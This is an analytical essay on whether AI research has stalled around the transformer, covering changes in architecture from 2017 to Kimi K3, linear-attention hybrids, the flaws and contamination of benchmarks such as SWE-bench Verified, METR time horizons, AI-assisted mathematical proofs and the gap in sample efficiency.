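In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and added up the compute for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. About half of the innovations needed no more compute than OpenAI had used to train GPT-2. All the experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight graphics processors. A single Nvidia H100, released in 2022, could do that much arithmetic in little more than a day.

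This is good news for small groups, but the sample favours that result because Barnett started from innovations that had succeeded. The list leaves out ideas that looked bad in a small test and were dropped. It also omits failed experiments and the later work of checking that an idea still helps in a large model. Small groups have clearly been able to invent important methods, but showing that they work at full scale is a separate expense. The compute used to develop innovations that required real training runs has been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

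Small experiments mislead in the other direction too. Ho reports that Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said many ideas "look good at small scale" but disappoint at large scale. A company therefore has reason to distrust an outsider's promising result until someone has repeated it in a bigger model, which the outsider usually can't afford to do.

Forethought concludes, more hopefully, that scale-dependent ideas become easier to find as compute grows, because larger experiments gradually reveal gains that don't show up in small ones. If nobody had thought of the transformer until 2026, even a clumsy version might beat an LSTM a hundredfold in a large run, so researchers would not need much skill or luck to notice it.

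But only a few companies can try the idea in a large run. If these experiments' findings about scale are correct, conformity among those companies would do more harm than conformity among thousands of academics. Cost alone would not excuse it, because a useful test could be much smaller than the largest present training runs, which Forethought puts at about 10²⁶ FLOP. A test with 1% of that compute, 10²⁴ FLOP, would still be 25,000 times the total for the transformer paper, and it would show the hypothetical design above to be 32 times as efficient as the transformer.

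## How far the transformer has changed since 2017

Small experiments suggest that refinements to the transformer between 2017 and 2023 saved little compute, but they don't show how much of the original design is still in use. Developers of open models, which anyone can download, usually publish the architecture, so outsiders can check. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the designs of their strongest models secret, and those designs may differ from the open ones.

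### The parts, one by one

The 2017 transformer was a translation program. OpenAI's GPT-2 followed in 2019, DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in July 2026. According to *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* by the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it by far the largest open model at the time.

| Part | 2017 transformer | GPT-2 | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K3 |
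|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Multi-head, every layer | Multi-head, every layer | Latent, every layer | Latent in 24 layers, linear in 69 |
| Position encoding | Fixed wave patterns | Learned | Rotary | None |
| Normalisation | LayerNorm, after each step | LayerNorm, before each step | RMSNorm, before each step | RMSNorm |
| Feed-forward part | One network | One network | 256 experts, 8 chosen per token | 896 experts, 16 chosen per token |
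| Optimiser | Adam | Adam | AdamW | A form of Muon |
| First training objective | Next token of a translation | Next token | Next token and the one after | Next token |
| Later training | None | None | Examples and reinforcement learning | Examples and reinforcement learning |

Multi-head attention runs several sets of queries, keys and values in parallel. The model has to store every earlier token's keys and values while it generates text, which takes a lot of memory when the text is long. Latent attention stores a compressed version of them instead. Many other models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values.

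Attention alone ignores word order, so the 2017 design added sine and cosine values to each token's vector to mark its position. Rotary encoding instead rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so their match reflects the distance between the two tokens. K3 needs neither method because its linear layers process tokens in order.

Normalisation rescales the numbers inside the network so they don't grow or shrink too much. Doing this before each step makes deep networks easier to train. RMSNorm simplifies the original calculation. In the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, mixture-of-experts sends each token to only a few of many small networks. K3 therefore uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token.

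The optimiser is the rule for adjusting parameters. Adam sets a step size for each parameter separately, while Muon adjusts a whole table of parameters together. Moonshot used a version of Muon to train K3's predecessor on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss, according to *Kimi K2* (2025).

The overall design has stayed the same, though nearly every part has changed. All four models are stacks of layers that move information between positions and then process each position separately, and all learn by predicting tokens. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka remarks on "how structurally similar" GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are and calls the changes between them minor refinements.

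K3 departs further from the original, and so do other models. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts the designs of 101 models. Only three use plain multi-head attention, and one of those is GPT-2. Twenty-two include recurrent layers, which carry a running memory from token to token, but only one model has no attention.

Tan, Shen and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) found a similar spread when they classified 58 releases from 14 families of models in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*. None of the six releases from 2022 and 2023 mixed different kinds of attention or memory, compared with 9 of the 25 from 2024 and 2025 and 17 of the 27 from 2026. They conclude that designs are diversifying. However, their count of mixed designs includes models that only combine full attention with sliding-window attention, which covers a limited number of recent tokens. Almost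 anyone would still call such a model a transformer.

Five of the eleven models in their September 2026 list of leading open models have recurrent layers, and all eleven keep some way of looking up individual earlier tokens. K2-Horizon uses full grouped-query attention in every layer, as many models did in 2023. This conservative design evidently didn't hold it back much. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the model ranked first or second among open models on most tests of coding and tool use, though it was weaker at advanced science.

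Some developers have changed the stack of layers. According to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, GLM-5.4, announced in November 2026, runs 28 of its 78 layers twice. DeepSeek's September model splits its layers into an encoder and a decoder, as the 2017 transformer did but GPT-2 did not.

New components also spread quickly. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which uses a small extra network to select the earlier tokens the model attends to, now appears in models from Tencent, Mistral, Xiaomi and Moonshot. This could be herding, but open code lets rivals test a component before adopting it, so labs that copy it aren't necessarily ignoring their own evidence.

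### A memory of fixed size

Full attention keeps a record of every earlier token. Linear attention, which researchers introduced in 2020, keeps a single table of numbers, S, and updates it as each token arrives. In the simplest version,

S ← S + k vᵀ

where k is the new token's key and v is its value. To look something up, the layer multiplies the table by a query. The table never grows, so a text twice as long takes only twice as much work.

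The weakness is that entries pile up. Suppose a text gives a ticket price as 3 and later corrects it to 5, and the layer files both under the same key, of length 1. A lookup then returns 8. A later version, called DeltaNet, fixes this by storing only the difference between the new value and what the table already holds:

S ← S + k (v − Sᵀk)ᵀ

The layer finds 3, adds 2, and afterwards returns 5. Gated DeltaNet also lets old entries fade, and Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention lets different parts of the table fade at different rates. State-space layers such as Mamba use similar updates, derived from the mathematics of systems that change over time.

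All of these revive the idea behind recurrent networks, but unlike LSTMs, they can process blocks of a training text in parallel. Their table still has a fixed size and cannot hold every detail of a long document, so developers usually keep some attention layers. Even so, K3 needs only 27 kilobytes of growing memory per token, compared with 105 if all 93 layers used latent attention, according to SGLang, a project that makes software for running models. For a million tokens, that is about 27 gigabytes instead of 105.

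### Tests under equal training

Researchers have to train both designs in the same way to learn whether the new layers are better or only more efficient. In the largest such test here, *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 48 billion parameters each, 3 billion of them active per token, on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, each run took about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, thousands of times more than the experiments that compared transformers with LSTMs. One model used full attention throughout. The other two had three linear layers for each full attention layer, and one used Gated DeltaNet for its linear layers while the other used Kimi Delta Attention.

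| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 71.6 | 70.6 | 72.9 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 83.7 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| Programming (EvalPlus) | 59.5 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| Average on long texts | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

Kimi Linear beat full attention on all five, though some margins are small enough to be chance. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid had mixed results, so replacing attention layers does not always help. A version of Kimi Linear with rotary position encoding averaged 51.8 on long texts, slightly below full attention, so its gain on long texts depended on removing that encoding as well as on the new layers.

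In smaller runs, *Kimi Linear* compared different mixes of linear and full-attention layers by perplexity (the exponential of the loss, where lower is better). Perplexity was 5.77 with full attention alone, 5.65 with three linear layers per full-attention layer, and 5.82 with fifteen. The best mix was therefore only about 2 per cent better than full attention, and too few full-attention layers made the model worse. Moonshot had invented one of the designs it was testing, but in separate scaling experiments it ran the hybrid with settings tuned for full attention, which should have favoured full attention.

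Other comparisons agree that a mixture works best. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compares 72 models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, covering six kinds of linear layer and five mixing ratios. General text prediction hardly depended on the ratio, but recall of details improved with more attention layers. *Every Attention Matters* (2025), from the developers of the Ring models, fitted scaling laws to hybrids and pure attention and found hybrids consistently ahead. In *2Mamba2Furious* (2026), small Llama-style models with all their attention replaced by Mamba-2 came close to matching those with attention, and much closer than models with the original linear attention did.

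Alibaba adopted the three-to-one pattern with Gated DeltaNet for its Qwen models. The largest Qwen3.5 has 60 layers, 15 of them full attention, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). In nine months, Moonshot went from the 48-billion-parameter Kimi Linear to K3, which is 58 times larger. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that scaling was about 2.5 times more efficient than for K2, which is a year older. It attributes the gain to architecture, data and training recipe together, but does not separate their effects.

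These tests suggest that some alternatives to full attention can compete at scale, but they give little evidence that conformity kept researchers from finding a vastly better design. The measured gains in quality are modest, and the main benefit is that processing long texts takes fewer computing resources.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

In January 2025 the Chinese company MiniMax released MiniMax-01, a large hybrid model with one full-attention layer in every eight. That October MiniMax returned to full attention in every layer for its next main model, M2. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pre-training, explained the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

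The hybrid had matched full attention on the standard tests of the time. MiniMax noticed only at larger scale that it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which means connecting several facts, such as finding a person's manager and then that manager's office. The team devised a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it passed, but could not tell whether the test would still reliably measure this ability in a bigger model. Sun also complained that software for linear attention was immature, so much of the theoretical saving was hard to achieve in practice.

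The first complaint has some theoretical support. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that, on tasks where each lookup depends on the previous one, adding even an enormous number of linear layers to a few attention layers helps very little. But the proof covers only this type of task, and it doesn't show how often practical work runs into the limit.

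MiniMax's published figures are for a different hybrid, which combined full attention with sliding-window attention. In *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), full attention and the hybrid both scored 99 at retrieving several items from 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, full attention still scored 99, but the hybrid scored 93. Full attention also led by 54.7 to 50.2 on a test of repairing software, while the hybrid did better at following instructions.

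The comparison was not quite fair, because MiniMax had converted a model that already used full attention. Sun explains that some of the model's attention heads had learned early in training to search the whole text, and that later training could hardly change them. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, reports that sliding-window hybrids can match or beat full attention if each head can also attend to nothing, though Sun denies that lacking this option was MiniMax's problem.

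I would expect a conformist company never to have released a hybrid in the first place.

 

MiniMax dropped its own published design after finding faults in it, which looks much more like responding to evidence than herding. The complaint about software is closer to a description of lock-in.

Outsiders were quicker to follow a leader. *Trouble in LA LA Land* (tscholak, 2025), by a researcher whose team was working on hybrids, describes how people online decided within days that efficient attention was dead, although MiniMax had said only that it wasn't ready. Moonshot published favourable results for Kimi Linear the same week. By June 2026 MiniMax had moved again, to a model with sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers.

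### Large changes outside the architecture

Diffusion language models start from a masked or scrambled text and repair it over several rounds, filling in many positions at once instead of producing one token after another. Dubach reports that LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, matched Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size, and that Google's Gemini Diffusion produced 1,479 tokens a second. LLaDA and Llama 3 were trained on different data, so we can't tell from their similar scores which method is better. LLaDA also uses a transformer, so a switch to diffusion would replace next-token prediction but could leave the architecture nearly intact.

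Reinforcement learning for reasoning has already had a much larger effect. In a common version, the model writes out several long attempts at a problem with a checkable answer, and each attempt receives

advantage = its score − the average score

Suppose two of eight attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training then makes the steps in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore depends on earlier training to make the model good enough to succeed occasionally.

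DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 this way on top of DeepSeek-V3, without changing the architecture. MiniMax also kept the same architecture from M2 to M2.7, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* attributes most of M2's practical ability to the training that followed pre-training. Anyone who judges the turnover of ideas by architecture alone will therefore miss what may be the most important change in the field since 2022.

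Reasoning training also created demand for new architectures. Models that write very long answers use more computation for attention, and Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason for developing Kimi Linear.

### How long until the next paradigm?

Whether any of this is a new paradigm depends on how large a change has to be to count as one. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, which the writer Scott Alexander published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, suggests thinking of paradigms as branches of a family tree. It dates neural networks to the 1950s, modern deep learning to 2010, the transformer to 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback to 2022 and step-by-step reasoning to 2024. Someone who thinks human-level AI needs a new paradigm should say how far back the new branch must start.

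Alexander then estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they already have. If a paradigm is t years old, the chance of a successor within x years is

x / (t + x)

The formula assumes that we are observing the paradigm at a random moment in its life. If it is nine years old and will last less than twelve in total, we must be in the last quarter of its life, and a random moment has a 25 per cent chance of falling there.

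| Paradigm | Age in 2026 | 25% chance of a successor within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 16 years | 5.3 years | 16 years |
| Transformer | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
| Human-feedback training | 4 years | 1.3 years | 4 years |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years |

Alexander concludes that needing a new paradigm is no reason to expect human-level AI to be far off, since a 25 per cent chance within three to five years is too large to ignore.

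The formula is right on average for a paradigm of any length if it is applied at random moments, so it contains no information about AI. Alexander's tree dates the multi-layer perceptron to 1967 and its successor, deep learning, to 2010. In 1977 the formula would have given even odds of a successor by 1987, 23 years too early. In 1997 it would have given even odds by 2027, 17 years too late.

The estimate also depends on whether the transformer's age is measured in years or in research effort. If new paradigms depend on effort, and effort doubles every 21 months as ICLR submissions have, the field will do as much research in the next 21 months as it has since 2017. The same rule then gives a 50 per cent chance of a successor within those 21 months and a 25 per cent chance within about nine. Alexander similarly argues that the growing number of researchers offsets the difficulty of finding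 new ideas, so applying the rule to years probably overstates the wait. But if most newcomers work on the transformer, as the critics complain, the effort to replace it may have grown much more slowly.

Even a successor as important as the transformer might not be the one human-level AI requires. For someone who thinks a particular ability is missing, the chance of an advance that supplies it is lower than the 25 per cent chance of any comparable advance.

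Alexander also argues that leading companies won't risk a new paradigm while scaling still works, and that if it stopped working, they would spend a few months trying existing proposals and continue from there. The first claim is too strong. Moonshot and Alibaba replaced most of their attention layers while larger models were still getting better, because the new layers needed less computation for long texts. Google also switched from recurrent networks to the transformer while recurrent networks were still improving. Alexander may be right about designs that need different chips or a different kind of training, since those would be harder to try.

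A few months also seems too short. Linear attention took five years to go from its first version to MiniMax-01, and another year and a half to reach K3. Much of that time went into making it work, because the early versions did worse than full attention even on short texts. A company that waited for scaling to fail before looking at alternatives would have had to do that work first, unless someone else had kept working on it.

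## What benchmark scores and capability tests show

AI systems can do far more than they could two years ago, whether or not the changes in their design count as new ideas. Companies usually demonstrate this with benchmark scores, but scores are easy to misread, and misreading them can make progress look either faster or slower than it is.

### How a good benchmark wore out

SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, went wrong in most of the ways a benchmark can. Each problem comes from a bug report or feature request that a programmer resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report or request and the code as it stood before the fix, and must change the code to resolve the issue. It must pass every test in a set it never sees. Some tests check that the issue is resolved, and others check that nothing else has broken.

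The original SWE-bench, from 2023, contained many unfair problems. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. This subset, SWE-bench Verified, was a good measure for about a year. Then the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. Anyone following this benchmark alone might have thought that AI's progress in programming was stalling.

OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 82 had serious flaws. In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow. One problem asks that a program read Python's type hints, but its tests look for a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct solution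 that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests were too wide. One problem describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two others.

If all 82 were impossible, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6 per cent. The best models were already close to that, so the slowdown probably came more from the test than from the models.

Yet scores later rose well above this supposed ceiling. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports a score of 93.9 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview. To score that high, a model has to solve at least 50 of the 82 flawed problems. Some may have been less broken than the engineers thought, and a strong model can sometimes guess what a test requires. But the model may also have seen the answers in training, since the projects and their fixes are public and developers train models on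 public code.

OpenAI found clear signs of such leaks. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, and all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording for some of them. Gemini could do this for one problem when given only its identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a setting that the description left out, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added it.

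SWE-bench Verified therefore understated progress when flawed tests rejected good work, and overstated it when models had memorized the answers. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed". Ten weeks after OpenAI stopped, Import AI still called it a reliable proxy for coding ability. Both positions make some sense. A model that scores 94 per cent is very probably a better programmer than one that scores 75, but the scores are a poor guide to how much better.

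Counting records across many benchmarks doesn't solve this. If a company reports twenty scores and twelve of them test mathematics or programming, one improvement in training can produce twelve records. Benchmark designers also prefer tasks that a computer can grade. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that this preference selects well-defined tasks and leaves out the messiness of real work, even within computer science. Better tests for each problem would not correct that bias.

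### Many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with part of the problem by estimating how hard each benchmark is. It uses the method that Ho and colleagues developed to combine 38 benchmarks, which assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α depends on how much the difficulty of its questions varies. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores.

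Suppose three models have taken two tests, and α is 1 for both.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | Not taken |
| Model B | 95% | 27% |
| Model C | Not taken | 73% |

By the equation, a model that scores 73 per cent is 1 unit above the test's difficulty, one that scores 95 per cent is 3 units above, and one that scores 27 per cent is 1 unit below. Model B is therefore 2 units more capable than model A, and model C is 2 units more capable than model B, which makes C 4 units more capable than A, although A and C never took the same test.

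The example also shows why raw gains are misleading. The same difference in capability puts model C only 4 points ahead of model B on the easy test, where C would score about 99 per cent, but 46 points ahead on the hard one.

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models. The best models gained 0.55 units a year (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65). Epoch AI updates the index on a different numerical scale, and reports that the best models have gained on it about twice as fast since early 2024 as before.

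This is good evidence against a slowdown, but "twice as fast" is less exact than it sounds. A single number cannot capture models' different strengths. For instance, Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than expected from their overall capability, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. The recent speed-up also came around the time developers began training models to reason on problems with checkable answers. If new benchmarks consist mostly of such problems, the index will rise faster than general ability.

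By contrast, Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind said its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up even though AI now wrote most of its production code. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company put down to more compute and organisational investment. This finding and Epoch AI's can both be right, because Epoch AI tracks the best model from any company. If several companies compete for the lead, the top score can rise faster than any one company's scores.

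A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. This claim is hard to reconcile with October's report unless the effect is very new or is offsetting a slowdown elsewhere.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found a much larger acceleration. It quotes Anthropic's explanation that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes it knows things its rivals don't. These could be new research ideas or practical know-how of the kind Kuhn would have called normal science.

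### The length of task a model can finish

METR's best-known measure expresses ability in hours of human work. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays specialists to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses their times to rate the difficulty. It runs each AI model six times on every task, then fits a curve for the chance of success. One can write the curve as

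P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, and β determines how sharply its success falls on longer tasks. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent time horizon is then one hour.

The time is how long a person takes, and the model usually finishes several times faster. METR also compares models with people who are new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire, so someone who already knows the code might do a "four-hour" task in much less time.

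*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the longest time horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours.

But the 95 per cent confidence interval for that figure runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Time horizons can saturate like any other benchmark, and METR had too few tasks hard enough to challenge the model. It now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable.

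The trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every set of assumptions. A systematic error in the human times could still shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

However, equal steps on this scale may not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to test whether difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. It does over most of the range, but tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The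 best models crossed the easy stretch around 2023 and 2024, so some of the growth in those years may come from the choice of scale.

A more serious objection is that these tasks are tidier than ordinary work. Naam compares time horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index with figures that OpenAI and Google have released for real tasks inside the companies. For 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gives the best model an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's in-house figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. When Naam compares figures for the same models, the gaps shrink to 33-fold and 41-fold.

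Gaps this large show that a time horizon on METR's tasks guarantees little about performance elsewhere, but they don't measure ability alone. Some requests inside a company are impossible or too vague for anyone to carry out. If this were true of 15 per cent of tasks at every length in the example above, the model would have to succeed on 94 per cent of the feasible tasks to reach 80 per cent overall. It can do that only for tasks of up to 15 minutes, so its 80 per cent horizon would fall from an hour to 15 minutes with no change in its ability.

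Impossible tasks would therefore explain a fourfold gap more easily than a 33-fold one. They also don't explain Naam's finding that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. Progress may well be slower on messy work than on METR's tasks, though four months is a short period to judge from.

### Freelance projects, office work and judgement

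The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, rather than on tidy puzzles. It measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent initially scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 21 per cent for both its Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

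This is a very large change in thirteen months. Since it concerns finished work for paying clients, it suggests that the gains extend beyond questions with a single right answer. But a freelance project comes with a written brief and a clear end, which many jobs lack. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

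In November, METR extended its tests in the same direction, adding much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises them. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at judgement than at coding. They did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

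Sayash Kapoor, whose essay with Narayanan began the dispute over herding, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. The results matter to that dispute because choosing a research direction also takes judgement. Developers can train a model on thousands of programming problems by running the code it writes, but they have no quick way to check whether a research direction was good.

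### Mathematics

The most striking results of autumn 2026 came from mathematics, where checking is unusually reliable. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize each. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), OpenAI wrote out its results in full in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

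On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, sets a tight limit on how much the count of primes below any given number can differ from a standard estimate. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in mathematics. The same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result on Navier–Stokes than OpenAI's.

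The proof of the Riemann hypothesis consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean code than people had ever written. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof-checkers the next day and confirmed that every step was valid.

These results show that current AI can do more than repeat what it has read. Neither problem had a known solution, so leaked answers cannot explain the success. Alpöge still played a large part. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports his account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

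Nobody yet understands the proof as a whole. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians can be sure the hypothesis is true without knowing whether the proof depends on a deep new idea or on an enormous combination of familiar ones.

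Benchmark scores show that AI capabilities are rising fast, most clearly on work that a computer can check, but they don't show whether the cause is a new way of learning, better practice problems or more spending on an old method.

On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models gain 0.55 units a year. The figures suggest that training compute, if it grows fourfold a year, accounts for roughly 0.23 of those units. The rest, more than half, combines the effects of cleaner data and new ideas, which the other efficiency estimates also do not separate.

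### Learning from less data

Critics who think AI's central methods have stalled often point to sample efficiency, which is how much a learner achieves for each example it sees. In his essay *The sample efficiency black hole* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that developers have improved it much in recent years. On this view, models have improved mainly because companies train them on more and better data.

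Patel compares how much language people and models learn from. Someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour for 16 hours a day takes in about 210 million words by age 18, which Patel rounds to 200 million tokens. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times as much as a person gets, and 200 trillion is a million times as much, so the often-repeated "million-fold" gap is the top of a wide range.

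The figure for people, 2,000 words per waking hour, is not obviously too low, since it amounts to about 13 minutes of continuous speech an hour at an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute.

Patel finds the same pattern in particular skills. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even if the teenager's previous 16 years all count as practice, self-driving car companies have needed at least a thousand times as much data. Companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes that teach a model to tidy up Word documents or draft legal filings. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt one problem hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do it once or twice.

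Patel also argues that laggards could not catch up so quickly if the leaders' advantage lay in clever methods. Open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Patel thinks this is because rivals can use distillation to copy the benefits of a leading model's data, but not its design, which stays secret. That is plausible, but rivals may also catch up because researchers change jobs and companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek publish good designs of their own.

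A common objection to the comparison with people, and the first that Patel takes up, is that evolution gave people a head start, so billions of years of it should count as training. But the human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four kinds, so it holds at most 750 megabytes. That is enough to store about 375 million parameters at the usual precision, and Kimi K3 has more than 7,000 times as many. Evolution cannot have passed on much knowledge of the world in so little space, but it could have passed on a very good way of learning, which is what Patel thinks AI lacks.

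People also learn from sight, touch and movement, which a count of words leaves out. This omission weakens the comparison for driving and for common sense about objects, but less so for language, since people who are blind from birth still learn to speak fluently.

A better objection is that models learn a much broader range of things than any one person does. A leading model can work in dozens of languages and answer questions in law, medicine and physics that no single person could. If it has acquired the equivalent of a thousand different educations, a 500,000-fold gap shrinks to 500-fold for each one, which is still large.

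Developers have also had little reason to use less text. They trained models on as much as they did because more text made the models better, and nobody knows how little would have been enough. The human figure, by contrast, is roughly what a person needs to become a competent adult. Once trained, a model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions, though it doesn't retain them after the conversation ends.

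These objections make the gap smaller than it first appears, but they don't eliminate it. To judge whether the field has stalled, we need to know whether the gap is shrinking over time. Researchers could find out by training each year's methods on the same small collection of text and comparing the results. The grid experiment on recipes and datasets came close, but it held compute constant, not data. Such measurements have been rare since tables of benchmark scores replaced the plots of learning speed that Koch and Peterson describe. Patel's claim that progress is "not clear" is therefore fair, but it rests more on a lack of measurements than on evidence of a standstill.

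Early in 2026, Patel predicted that superintelligence would take most of a decade or longer. In November, Patel revised that forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, predicting that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

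Patel doesn't have to retract the June essay because of this. Companies can make a model that learns inefficiently very capable if they can produce enough data for it, and mathematics supplies endless problems with checkable solutions. A model that matched the best AI researchers might also discover a more efficient way of learning, and the stalled measure would then start to improve.

### Can AI supply new methods?

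*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's direct test of this possibility. Epoch AI chose a recent training technique called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It then asked two models that had never seen the SDPO paper to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing method. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The models had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results.

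On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement. But it made training much slower, and at equal training times it achieved 15 per cent. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

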